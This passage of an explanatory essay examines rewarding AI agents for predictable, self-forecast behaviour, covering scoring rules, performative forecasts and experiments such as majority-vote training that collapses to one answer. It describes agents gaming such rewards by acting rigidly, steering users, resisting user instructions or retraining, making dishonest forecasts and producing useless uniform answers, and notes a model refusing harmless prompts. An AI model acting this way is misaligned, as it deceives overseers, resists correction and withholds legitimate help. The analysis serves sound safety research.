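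*w* > 8*e* / H(*e*)

Under the quadratic rule, the adaptive agent loses 2*e*(1 − *e*) instead of H(*e*), so the threshold is 4 / (1 − *e*).

| Probability of the signal | Average task value lost by rigidity | Logarithmic score lost by adapting | Rigidity earns more above this *w* (logarithmic) | Rigidity earns more above this *w* (quadratic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.500 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
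| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.056 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.0079 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

Under the logarithmic rule, an agent stops responding to the rarest events first. If *w* is 1.2, it does best to respond to a signal that comes once in a hundred days but to ignore one that comes once in a thousand, although responding is worth the same 8 each time. An honest agent has to give the rarer response a lower probability, and the rule penalises improbable actions heavily. Doing B after giving it a probability of 0.001 scores 6.9*w* less than doing A.

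The quadratic rule mostly avoids this effect because its penalties are bounded. A developer worried about rare events therefore has a reason to prefer it, though the two values of *w* are not on the same scale.

High stakes also protect a response. If ignoring the one-in-a-thousand signal caused a loss of 800 instead of 8, the logarithmic threshold would rise from 1.0 to about 101. This only helps if the task reward reflects the full loss.

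The agent could also respond to the signal only some of the time, but this never gives the highest total reward. If *b* is the overall probability of B, the task reward rises linearly with *b*, while the entropy penalty is concave, rising steeply at first and then levelling off. The total is therefore highest either at *b* = 0, where the agent never responds, or at *b* = *e*, where it always does. With *e* = 0.2 and *w* = 3.2, both of these policies get a total of about 8.4, while responding to half the signals gets only 8.2. As a developer raises *w*, the best policy switches abruptly from responding to every signal to responding to none.

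An agent in training may not make that jump, because training usually changes behaviour in small steps. The policy it reaches may therefore depend on where it starts, as well as on which policy earns more. At *e* = 0.2, unless *w* is above about 5.8, an agent that already adapts loses reward if it responds slightly less often, so it could stay adaptive well past the threshold of 3.2. A rigid agent can also get stuck. If *w* is 3, adapting earns slightly more than rigidity, but as a rigid agent starts to respond, its total reward falls until it responds to about a third of the signals, and doesn't return to its starting level until it responds to about 86%.

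With a flat bonus for matching the prediction, like the one for booking the nine o'clock train, the agent by contrast deviates exactly when the gain, here 8, is larger than the bonus, however rare the signal is. This makes a flat bonus easier to set, but it yields less information, because an agent that does A 60% of the time and one that does it 99% of the time would both predict "A".

### Forecasts with conditions

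The adaptive agent loses reward only because it is uncertain whether the signal will arrive. It can predict exactly what it will do in either case, but the forecast format has no way to express this. A conditional forecast, such as "A, unless the signal comes, in which case B", would let the agent state its behaviour exactly.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simple way to score a conditional forecast. The scorer sees which condition occurred, then applies an ordinary scoring rule to the part of the forecast for that condition. If the ordinary rule is proper, so is the conditional version, at least where the forecast doesn't influence the outcome.

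In the example, the adaptive agent is now certain of its action in both conditions, so it always gets the maximum logarithmic score of 0. The rigid agent gets the same score but loses 8*e* in task value, so the adaptive agent earns more however large *w* is.

However, this works only for conditions that the forecast names. If a second signal, which the agent did not foresee, also makes B better, the agent faces the same problem as before when the first signal is absent. It can reserve some probability for surprises and accept a lower expected score because of the added entropy, or it can forecast A with certainty. If it then did B, its logarithmic score would be minus infinity unless the developers had capped the penalty. Under the quadratic rule, doing B would reduce its reward by 2*w*, so a gain of 8 would still make B worthwhile if *w* was below 4.

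An agent could list more conditions, but a forecast with hundreds of exceptions is hard for an overseer to use. A condition such as "unless I judge that B is better" would give the overseer almost no information because it covers every case, so the conditions have to be events that someone else can check. The scorer also never tests the parts of the forecast whose conditions don't occur, so an agent could say anything about how it would respond to a signal that never comes and its score wouldn't drop.

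Conditional forecasts are also less useful to an overseer who has to prepare in advance. To decide whether to get ready for A or B, the overseer needs to know how likely the signal is, as well as what the agent will do if it comes.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

In these examples, the forecast only describes behaviour, but a forecast may also affect the behaviour it describes. An agent may become more likely to take the train after reading its own prediction that it will. Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts.

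Oesterheld and colleagues use a function *f* to analyse performative predictions. If the forecaster reports *p*, the true probabilities become *f*(*p*). An honest forecast has to be a fixed point, where *f*(*p*) = *p*, so that it is still accurate after it has influenced the outcome. At least one fixed point exists whenever *f* is continuous.

There may be several fixed points, meaning forecasts that match the probability they bring about. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%, so the AI could honestly report any of them. Under the logarithmic rule, the 60% forecast earns −0.67 on average, while 10% and 90% both earn −0.33. The AI therefore has a reason to avoid 60%, but no reason to prefer 10% to 90%, even though the bank is safer at 10%.

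Often the best-paid forecast isn't honest at all. Suppose an agent would otherwise take the train with probability 0.7, and its forecast moves the true probability a quarter of the way towards whatever it reports:

*f*(*p*) = 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × *p*

The only honest forecast is 0.7, which earns an expected quadratic score of 0.58. If the agent reports 0.8, the true probability becomes 0.725. The forecast is then wrong by 7.5 percentage points but earns 0.59, because exaggerating makes the outcome more certain, and this raises the score by more than the inaccuracy lowers it.

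This happens because a very small exaggeration barely reduces accuracy, while the gain from a more certain outcome is proportional to the exaggeration. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for any strictly proper rule, there is some function *f* from forecasts to outcome probabilities under which a dishonest forecast scores higher than the only honest one. If *f* is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best forecast is almost never an honest one (a fixed point of *f*), unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. An agent with full control over its behaviour can avoid the inaccuracy by making one action certain, which makes its forecast perfectly honest and its behaviour as narrow as possible.

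They also limit how large the error can be:

error ≤ (influence of the forecast × steepness of G) / curvature of G

Influence here means the most that the true probabilities can change per unit change in the forecast. With two outcomes and the quadratic rule, the error is at most the influence times the forecast's distance from 0.5, so forecasts that have little effect on behaviour can't be far wrong. In the train example, this limit is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, which equals the actual error.

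For forecasts with two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as the developer likes, but it has to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. For example, it might pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. Even then, the forecaster prefers the most extreme of the available fixed points. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) also finds a simple class of rules that deters manipulation, for two outcomes and particular kinds of influence, one of which has the same form as the *f* in the train example. With three or more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper rule can reduce the error below a level that depends on the forecast's influence. Agents usually have more than two possible actions, so redesigning the rule helps little.

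To estimate how large the errors might be in practice, they generated 1,000 random linear functions with five outcomes and found the highest-reward forecast for 948 of them. On average, the forecast was 0.10 from the true probabilities and 0.15 from the fixed point, measured by Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences). The functions were artificial, so the figures show that sizeable errors are possible, but not how often real agents would make them.

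### Updating the forecast but not the behaviour

The incentive to change the outcome disappears if training treats the outcome as given. Oesterheld and colleagues describe several methods based on this idea. The simplest is to make a forecast, observe the probabilities that result, and use them as the next forecast. In the train example, a forecast of 0.8 leads to a true probability of 0.725. Forecasting 0.725 leads to 0.706, and the forecasts approach the honest forecast of 0.7. If there are several fixed points, the starting forecast, not the score, determines which one the process reaches.

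Gradient training can also remove the incentive to influence outcomes if it calculates how the score would change with the forecast while holding the outcome constant. An ordinary policy gradient brings the incentive back, because it also reinforces forecasts that scored well by changing the outcome. Developers could also bring it back by accident if they tried many training set-ups and kept the one whose models scored highest overall.

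When an agent predicts itself, training may also change the outcome directly by altering the agent's behaviour. Updating only the forecast, as *Self-CTRL* does in explanation training, avoids this. If the agent in the A-and-B example already adapts, its best forecast gives B a probability of *e*. It still scores less than a rigid agent would, but training does not change its behaviour to close the gap, so the pressure towards rigidity disappears at every value of *w*. This works only if the agent acts without seeing its forecast, or if training ignores the forecast's effect on the action. Behaviour may still drift, but the score no longer pushes it towards simplicity.

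### Five ways to raise the score

Developers who reward accurate self-prediction usually want the agent to know itself better, but the agent can raise its score in four other ways.

An agent can forecast more vaguely, as the models in the early *Self-CTRL* runs did. A strictly proper scoring rule prevents this if the developers fix the list of outcomes in advance. Under the logarithmic rule, an agent that does A 90% of the time scores −0.33 on average for predicting A with 90% probability and −0.69 for predicting it with 50%. If the agent chooses its own categories, it can again score better by being vague.

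It can act more simply, as the rigid agent does when it always chooses A.

Instead of ignoring signals, an agent might choose tasks in which signals rarely come, or avoid looking for them. It might also steer the people it advises. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* considers an expert that predicts the result of each option before someone chooses between them, and shows that an expert paid for accuracy has a reason to push the decision towards the more predictable option. Similarly, an agent that predicts how well it would do on several tasks could persuade its user to choose the most predictable one.

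Finally, the agent can resist being changed. If it predicts A and the user then tells it to do B, obeying lowers its score. Retraining can also lower its score if developers check a prediction after an update that the agent didn't allow for. Predicting "A, unless the user tells me otherwise" removes the penalty for obeying. Developers can also check predictions soon after they are made, before any update.

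| How the agent raises its score | Flat bonus for a match | Proper rule | Proper rule with conditional forecasts | Proper rule, updating only forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing itself better | Pays only for finding the likeliest action | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Forecasting more vaguely | Pays if vague predictions count as matches | Blocked if outcomes are fixed | Blocked if outcomes and conditions are fixed | Blocked if outcomes are fixed |
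| Acting more simply | Pays | Pays | Blocked for named conditions | Blocked |
| Seeking calmer surroundings | Pays | Pays | Blocked for named conditions | Blocked |
| Resisting change | Pays | Pays | Blocked if the forecast names the change | Blocked |

Hudson solves the steering problem by having several experts compete in a zero-sum contest, in which one expert's gain is another's loss, so none of them benefits from a more predictable decision. A developer might adapt this to self-prediction by subtracting an outside predictor's score from the agent's own. If both forecast well, acting more simply raises both scores equally, so the agent gains nothing from it. But the agent could then benefit from being hard for the outsider to predict, which is the opposite of what an overseer wants.

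### Paying for results as well as accuracy

A similar problem arises in prediction markets, where people earn money by forecasting events. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, point out that a company market on whether a product will launch successfully may reward an employee for sabotaging the launch. They identify all the proper scoring rules that never give a forecaster a reason to act against the organiser's interests. With *n* forecasters, however, the organiser may have to pay on the order of *n* times as much as with an ordinary rule. That matters less in training, where the reward is a number rather than money.

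Ordinary rules can also be safe if the forecaster has enough at stake elsewhere. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) models two employees who work on a project and bet on whether it will succeed. If hard work brings each of them a net benefit or a net cost within a certain range, they forecast truthfully and work as hard as they would without the market. If the effort makes no difference to them, the market may distort both their work and their forecasts. Similarly, in the A-and-B example, the payment doesn't change the best policy when *w* is below the threshold, but if A and B are equally good for the task, any positive *w* favours the more predictable choice.

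A rule can reward accurate forecasts of a quantity, such as the time a task takes, without ever rewarding worse work, but some rules do reward it. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) considers a programmer who helps to forecast when she will finish a task and also decides how fast to work. Suppose her score falls with the square of the forecast error. If the forecast is six days and she finishes in five, she scores higher by waiting a day to report that she has finished. She also has a reason to choose a slow, steady method over one that is faster on average but varies more in how long it takes.

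Bacon and colleagues describe all the rules that reward both an honest forecast of the average time and the fastest possible work. For tasks that take less than ten days, one such rule is:

score = −20 × actual time + 2 × actual time × forecast − forecast²

The best forecast is still the expected time. But after a forecast of six days, finishing in five scores −76 and waiting until the sixth scores −84, so delaying no longer raises the score. Adding a constant to every score can make them positive without changing the incentives. With an honest forecast, the expected score depends only on the average time, so making the time more consistent doesn't raise it. However, the company learns only the average time, not how much the time might vary.

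The Soviet Union applied a related idea to whole enterprises from 1971. Under the previous system, planners set an output target and paid a bonus for meeting it, so managers understated what they could produce in order to get an easy target. In 1976, the economist Martin Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model*, analysed a reform that let managers choose their own targets. The planners first propose a tentative target and a bonus for meeting it. The manager then picks a target, which changes the planned bonus, and the final payment depends on output:

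planned bonus = tentative bonus + β × (chosen target − tentative target)

if output meets the target: bonus = planned bonus + α × (output − chosen target)

if output falls short: bonus = planned bonus − γ × (chosen target − output)

The coefficients must satisfy 0 < α < β < γ. The official standards required α to be at least 30% below β, and γ at least 30% above it. Suppose β is 1, α is 0.7 and γ is 1.3, and the planners propose a target of 100 with a bonus of 50. A manager who knows the enterprise will produce 110 earns the largest bonus, 60, by choosing 110 as the target. Choosing 100 or 120 would earn 57.

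The scheme pays for the level of output as well as for accuracy. A manager who promises 90 and delivers 90 gets a bonus of 40, much less than one who promises 100 and delivers 110. Because α is positive, every extra unit of output adds to the bonus even if it wasn't predicted, so a manager never gains by holding back output to match the target. A score for accuracy alone would rate a perfectly forecast 90 and a perfectly forecast 110 equally.

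If output is uncertain, the enterprise does best to announce a target that it will meet with probability (γ − β) / (γ − α). With the coefficients above this is one half, so the manager announces the median. Planners who want targets that are more likely to be met can raise α or γ, or lower β. Weitzman also found that the scheme raises output towards the target. If an extra unit of effort costs the enterprise less than γ, it will work harder to avoid falling short, which makes its announcements more dependable.

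The bonus still favours steady output. Suppose an enterprise could use a variable method that produces either 90 or 130 with equal probability, depending on how well it exploits changing conditions, or a routine that always produces 105. The variable method produces 110 on average but earns the manager an expected bonus of 54, while the routine earns 55. The manager would therefore choose the routine and give up five units of average output.

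Planners may be better off when a manager gives up some output for predictability. Weitzman recommended setting β to the real value of a unit promised in advance, α to the value of a unit that arrives unexpectedly, and γ to the harm done by an unexpected shortage. Advance notice matters most for basic materials, because a shortage spreads to every factory that uses them. With these coefficients, the manager gives up output for predictability only as far as the exchange benefits the planners. Weitzman found no evidence that Soviet planners had chosen their coefficients this way.

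His analysis covers a single period. If planners raise future targets after a good year, managers still have a reason to hold back. That reason is weaker than before, because the reform was meant to fix the coefficients for five years at a time. Snowberger (1977), in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, began to analyse this problem over two periods. An AI agent would have the same incentive to hold back if its developers based its future targets on its past performance.

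## What experiments show when predictability is rewarded

Scoring rules determine which behaviour earns the most reward, but training does not always find that behaviour. Researchers have rewarded predictability in small classifiers, simulated robots and language models. In each case something became simpler, sometimes losing only useless variety and sometimes so much that the model could no longer do its task.

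### Networks that predict their own activity

A neural network passes its input through layers of units, and each unit outputs a number called its activation. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, gave small networks two jobs at once. The networks had to classify an input and also predict the activations in one or two of their own layers. Training minimised a joint loss, which is a measure of error:

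loss = classification weight × classification error + self-modelling weight × average of (predicted activation − actual activation)²

Both the predictions and the activations depend on the network's parameters, so training can reduce the second term by improving the predictions or by making the activations easier to predict. Similarly, an agent can earn a consistency reward by predicting its own actions more accurately or by acting more simply.

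The networks classified handwritten digits, small colour photographs or film reviews. Premakumar and colleagues trained each version ten times and measured its complexity in two ways. The first was the spread of the parameters in the final layer, since a network with many of these near zero barely uses much of what it computes. The second was the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), which is roughly the number of parameters the network effectively uses. Before measuring, they removed the outputs that made the self-predictions so that every network had the same structure.

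Self-modelling reduced both the RLCT and the spread of parameters on all three tasks. The RLCT fell further as the self-modelling weight rose, but on photographs a higher weight did not reliably narrow the spread further.

Accuracy usually changed very little. The exceptions were the smaller digit networks, with 64 or 128 hidden units, which failed to learn the digits properly at self-modelling weights of 20 and 50. Networks with 256 or 512 units learned them properly at the same weights, so a weight that is harmless in one network may harm another.

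A network can become simpler without becoming rigid. These classifiers still gave different answers to different digits, including digits they had never seen. Similarly, the rule "take the coach if the operator cancels the train" is simple, but following it still means changing transport when the relevant fact changes. Simplicity can also help, because a simpler network is less likely to memorise chance patterns in its training data. On film reviews, self-modelling slightly improved accuracy. The networks did not make plans, so the experiment could not test whether self-prediction makes an agent stick to a plan for too long.

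It is also unclear whether self-knowledge contributed much to the effect. The digit networks predicted a layer's activations from those same activations, so they could in principle have copied them. *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, a post about the experiment, reports that the networks never learned to copy exactly. A reader replied that a network that copies imperfectly can reduce its error by shrinking the activations. For example, if it always predicts 90% of the true activation, an activation of 2 gives a squared error of 0.04, while an activation of 1 gives 0.01.

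Activation regularisation, a standard technique, shrinks activations directly, without self-prediction. The researchers said their loss also depends on how activations vary together, and agreed that comparing the two methods would be useful. Shrinkage alone would not easily explain the narrower spread of parameters in the final layer, because smaller activations need larger parameters to produce the same output. But without the comparison, the experiment shows that this loss simplifies networks without establishing why.

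Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, asked whether self-modelling also makes a network easier for other networks to read. Their networks used attention, which sets how strongly each part of an image influences later processing. Some also had an attention schema, meaning that they learned to predict their own attention, and this prediction made up 5% of the training objective. An observer network then tried to distinguish another network's real attention patterns from scrambled ones, a task on which guessing would be right 50% of the time.

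| | Observer has a schema | Observer has no schema |
|---|---|---|
| Observed network has a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Observed network has no schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Giving the observed network a schema improved readability much more than giving one to the observer, and had no significant effect on how well the networks classified images. However, the networks with a schema also had extra layers that switched off part of their attention, and observers received the attention patterns only after this step. These sparser patterns may be easier to tell from scrambled ones whether or not the network predicts itself.

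In another experiment, two networks coloured a picture together. They earned more for colouring new pixels and less if they both chose the same ones. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned 2.04 on average, mixed pairs 1.91, and pairs without schemas 1.76. In the mixed pairs, the network with the schema coloured few pixels for most of training, while its partner coloured more and more. Farrell and colleagues think the partner had learned to anticipate the network with the schema. If so, that network may have been easier to anticipate because it coloured so little.

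### Robots and cars that earn more for predictable movement

Reinforcement learning gives a more direct test, because the agents act and their actions have consequences. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, trained agents to maximise:

task reward − *k* × entropy rate

The entropy rate is the average uncertainty about the agent's next state, given its current one. The constant *k* works like the consistency weight *w*, but a learned model makes the predictions instead of the agent. It predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the agent loses reward in situations where the model's predictions tend to be wrong.

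The method counts only uncertainty about what each action will lead to, and ignores randomness in the agent's own choices. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that if an agent never chooses at random, minimising this simpler measure also minimises the full entropy rate. With this measure, the penalty mainly affects which situations the agent enters. If the result of every action were certain, the penalty would be the same whatever the agent did.

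The experiments used several values of *k* on simulated robots that learn to move. The table gives results for agents that always take their preferred action. Entropy is lower when movement is more predictable, and it can be negative because positions and speeds vary continuously.

| *k* | Walker: reward | Walker: entropy | Ant: reward | Ant: entropy | Half-cheetah: reward | Half-cheetah: entropy |
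|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 3,145 | 0.74 | 3,014 | 0.52 | 5,192 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 3,414 | −0.16 | 3,185 | 0.27 | 5,116 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 2,279 | −0.20 | 2,634 | −0.41 | 5,342 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 1,794 | −1.51 | 1,612 | −4.77 | 5,687 | −0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1,212 | −1.98 | 1,218 | −6.44 | 4,463 | −0.97 |

Rewards typically varied by 1,000 points or more, so the small gains in the table may be chance. But a little predictability evidently did not reduce these robots' rewards. At *k* = 0.5, the walker and the ant lost about 60% of their reward, while the half-cheetah lost only 14%. The ant's episodes lengthened from 808 steps to 986, but it earned only a third as much per step. The walker and the ant also kept to a tiny part of the range of positions and angles that the ordinary agents used, and the movements they lost included some that the task rewarded.

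The same kind of training made simulated cars on a motorway slow down and stop overtaking. At *k* = 0.5, average speed fell from 5.6 to 5.1, episodes lengthened from 24.4 steps to 29.6, and total reward rose from 18.9 to 21.0. Reward per step fell because the task rewards speed. On a roundabout, the cars instead kept a constant high speed. The roundabout was the main source of uncertainty, and driving fast got them out sooner.

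Two smaller tasks tested whether agents avoid uncertainty. In one, part of the floor was slippery and gave the agent a 35% chance of spinning in a random direction. Ordinary agents crossed it, but agents trained for predictability took a path around it. In the other, the agent could flip a switch to stop the moving obstacles, but doing so reduced its reward for reaching the goal from 1 to 0.95. Ordinary agents left the obstacles moving and tried to dodge them, while the predictable agents consistently stopped them.

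Avoiding a slippery floor is sensible, and 0.05 is a small loss for a clear path. But the penalty applies equally to uncertainty the agent should accept. A travel-booking agent trained this way might avoid an unfamiliar website that could have a cheaper ticket. It might also remove a source of surprise instead of learning to deal with it.

Berseth and colleagues introduced a related method in 2021, surprise-minimising reinforcement learning, which penalises an agent for entering states that have been rare in its experience. This can favour different behaviour from rewarding a low entropy rate. A guard who always walks the same round through twenty rooms has an entropy rate of zero, because each step is perfectly predictable from the last. A penalty on rare states would instead push the guard to stay in one or two familiar rooms.

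### Predictable from what?

An agent's actions may be predictable to someone who knows its situation but not to someone who knows only what it did before. You, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, reward the former kind of predictability:

reward = task reward + α × log(probability that a predictor gave to the action)

This is the logarithmic scoring rule, applied to a predictor that learns alongside the agent. The predictor uses the agent's previous action and a summary of the agent's state before and after the current action. As with a conditional forecast, a robot therefore loses little reward by reacting to a stumble if it reacts to similar stumbles in a similar way.

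You et al. tested their method on six tasks in which simulated robots stand, walk or run. They compared it with soft actor-critic (SAC), the same algorithm without the extra reward, and with two older methods for making behaviour simpler. Robust predictable control (RPC) limits how much information about its state the agent can use. LZ-SAC rewards actions that a model can predict from the agent's earlier actions alone. The table shows each method's average score on the six tasks and how much of that score it kept when conditions changed.

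| Method | Average score | Kept under strong action noise | Kept under strong sensor noise | Kept with body 50% heavier | Kept with body half as heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for predictability (SAC) | 599 | 89% | 78% | 73% | 70% |
| Predictable from the state and last action (You and colleagues) | 711 | 90% | 79% | 80% | 76% |
| Limited use of the state (RPC) | 534 | 91% | 80% | 79% | 74% |
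| Predictable from past actions (LZ-SAC) | 487 | 68% | 73% | 79% | 66% |

Rewarding actions that were predictable from the state raised the average score and made the robots more robust to changes in body mass, but it hardly helped with noise. LZ-SAC had the lowest average, and its score fell far more than the others' when noise disturbed its actions, plausibly because an action that fits the preceding sequence may be wrong once the robot has been knocked off course.

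The developers of the best-scoring method ran this comparison, so the size of the gaps should be treated with some caution. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested RPC and found that its effect on reward depended on the task. On the ant, a tight limit on information reduced the reward to 2,085, compared with 5,640 under a looser limit. On a hopping robot, the tighter limit did not reduce the reward (2,667, compared with 2,457 under the looser limit).

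You et al. used very small values of α: 0.0001 for one walking task and 0.00001 for the other five tasks. When they raised α to 0.01 on that walking task, the compressed file of the robot's movements halved in size, meaning the movements became much more repetitive. They do not report task scores at the higher values. Their results show that a small reward for predictability can improve movement, but not how large the reward can be without harming performance.

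Walking also suits the method, because a good gait repeats itself. The ordinary SAC walker moved erratically, so less variety of that kind is an improvement. You et al. expect the reward to do harm in tasks that need complex and unpredictable behaviour, such as poker.

### Language models that vote on their own answers

A majority vote over many of a model's answers can also determine the reward. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model answers the same question 64 times without being told the correct answer, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one.

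In an early experiment, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on the questions from each test without their answers. Its accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on another set of problems, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on graduate-level science questions. Models trained this way can become more accurate than the original model's majority vote, because the vote improves during training.

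Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. Rewarding predictability pushes the 40% towards 100%, so only wrong answers disappear. If the most common answer is wrong, the same process removes the right one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

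If two answers start with similar probabilities, chance can decide which one wins. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, trained three models on multiple-choice questions and treated a question as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the question sets they kept training on for 300 steps, no other answer overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 decided questions. On hard questions, the winner was often wrong.

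They also derived a formula for the race between the two leading answers. In the simplest case, where training on one answer does not affect the others, it is approximately:

chance that the runner-up wins = chance that *Z* > initial gap / (σ × √step size)

Here *Z* is a random number from the standard normal distribution, the gap is the leader's advantage in log-odds, and σ measures the noise in the votes. In one example, the runner-up wins 30% of the time. According to the formula, training with steps a quarter as large would reduce this to about 15%, because more votes would be counted before either answer gained a large lead. The result would be less random, but accuracy would improve only if the original leader was correct. In a real network, the answers share parameters, so training on unpopular answers can also change which answer wins.

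*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the same two sources of error. The most common answer in a sample may differ from the answer the model is most likely to give, or the model's most likely answer may itself be wrong. Sampling more answers helps only with the first problem.

### How the gains collapse

Longer training can erase the gains from the vote. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the same mathematics model with 32 answers per question and tested it on problems outside the training set. On two sets of training problems, its best results matched those of a model trained with the correct answers. When trained on DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it also improved quickly at first, but its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the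 model trained with correct answers kept improving.

The model's reward jumped at about the time its accuracy fell. It had begun to write almost random text, followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal policy under the reward, since identical answers always agree with the majority. Repeating one answer may also be easier to learn than solving math problems.

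*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a clearer case, a small model trained by majority vote on science problems. After 846 steps, it was giving 0 as its final answer regardless of the problem. On a problem about a sucrose solution, its reasoning correctly reached 68.4 grams, but it then answered 0 and received the full reward. The model was rigid in the strict sense, because its answer no longer depended on the information that should have determined it, even though the model could still work that information out.

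The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues show that a small set of questions with known answers can identify the best stopping point, but this reintroduces some of the outside information the method was meant to do without.

Other researchers have changed how the votes count. Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, treat a group of answers as a network of agreements and give graded rewards, so a correct minority can sometimes beat a larger wrong group. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, their method improved accuracy by 21.7 points on average, compared with 20.4 for majority voting. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also proposes a way to use information in minority answers, which a simple vote discards. *MS-TTRL* (2026) addresses problems with several correct answers, where an ordinary vote would reward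 only the most common one and so remove useful variety.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, also describes TTRL-Guard, which intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the votes. But the survey notes that even with such safeguards, the reward still depends on the model's own answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces this dependence by checking answers with outside tools, so a popular wrong answer can lose its reward.

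### Agreement with past judgements

A model can also earn a reward for agreeing with its earlier self. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, applied this to models that judge which of two responses is better. The model judges each pair eight times, and each verdict counts as +1 or −1. Training then rewards verdicts that match this label:

label = sign of (average of current verdicts + average of past labels)

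If the past labels all favoured response A but all eight new verdicts favour B, the two averages cancel, so the label is zero and the verdicts earn no reward in that round. If the next eight verdicts also favour B, the label switches to B. The memory therefore delays a switch from A to B but does not prevent it.

Qwen3-8B's average score on five benchmarks rose from 70.9 to 73.5 with this training, compared with 72.5 for training on human labels and 71.7 for an ordinary majority vote. When Liang and colleagues removed the memory, the score fell to 70.4, slightly below that of the untrained model, which suggests that in this case agreement with the past made the training signal more reliable.

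The judgements also became less dependent on the order of the two responses. On two of the benchmarks, a smaller model chose the better response in both orders 65.2% of the time after training, up from 59.9%. Since the order has nothing to do with quality, the variation that training removed was error. But accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.4% when Liang and colleagues replaced the part of the reward that favoured similar written critiques with a bonus for confident wording. They attribute the drop to confident mistakes and increasingly uniform outputs.

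### What carries over to self-prediction

Under a majority-vote reward, the model never forecasts its answer, so it can't raise its reward by knowing itself better, as it could under a reward for self-prediction. The vote also replaces the task reward, whereas developers would normally add a consistency reward to it. If the task reward were included, a model that answered 0 to every question would lose nearly all of that reward. The collapse therefore corresponds to a very large consistency weight *w*, and is weak evidence about the effect of a small one. Behaviour training in *Self-CTRL*, which had safeguards for helpfulness, led to a milder narrowing, in which the model refused 10% of harmless prompts.

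If training can change a model's answers, rewarding it for honest forecasts of those answers creates the same pressure towards uniformity as rewarding it for giving matching answers. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecast's average score is the sum of the squared probabilities of the model's possible answers, which is also the chance that two of its answers match.

Developers also cannot use a consistency score to tell when this has gone too far, because in the experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, the reward was highest when the answers had become useless. They need a separate measure of success at the task, preferably one that includes situations in which the usual answer is wrong.

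They also need to look at it early, because once a model gives one answer 95% of the time, it rarely produces the alternatives, and training has few chances to reward them. An agent trained to be predictable could get stuck in the same way. If it has stopped trying the coach, it won't discover that the coach has become faster than the train.

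## Justified and unjustified changes of plan in AI agents

An agent that never reconsiders its plan won't find out that the coach has become faster than the train, but reconsidering takes time. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) pointed out that the longer real agents deliberate, the more likely it is that the world will change and undermine the assumptions they started with.

### Bold and cautious agents

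Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, measured this trade-off in a version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and an agent scores by reaching or filling them before they disappear. A "bold" agent finished its whole plan before making another, while a "cautious" agent reconsidered at every opportunity. The best degree of commitment depended on how fast the world changed and how long planning took. Bold agents did well in slow worlds, where cautious ones spent time checking plans that were still good, but cautious agents did well when the world changed quickly and planning took little time.

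Suppose a plan has ten steps, and an agent loses 1 point each time it checks the plan and 40 points if it carries out a plan that has become useless. A cautious agent, which checks at every step, loses 10 points per plan. A bold agent never checks, so it loses 40 points whenever something important changes along the way. If checks always catch the change in time, the bold agent loses fewer points on average as long as the chance of such a change is below 25%. If each check loses 2 points instead of 1, that threshold rises to 50%.

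Ideally, an agent would reconsider only when doing so would change its plan. It can't know for certain whether it would without reconsidering, but it can watch for signals that are easy to check. For example, a travel agent doesn't need to compare every route again each minute if the operator sends cancellation notices.

When an agent built on a language model reconsiders its plan, it uses time and computation and risks replacing a good plan with a worse one.

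### Four cases and two rates

When an agent has declared a plan, it can keep or drop it, and either choice can be right or wrong:

| | Relevant information changed | Nothing relevant changed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps its plan | Kept wrongly: it buys a ticket for the cancelled train | Kept rightly: it books the nine o'clock train as planned |
| Agent drops its plan | Dropped rightly: it books the coach | Dropped wrongly: it books a slower coach although the train is running |

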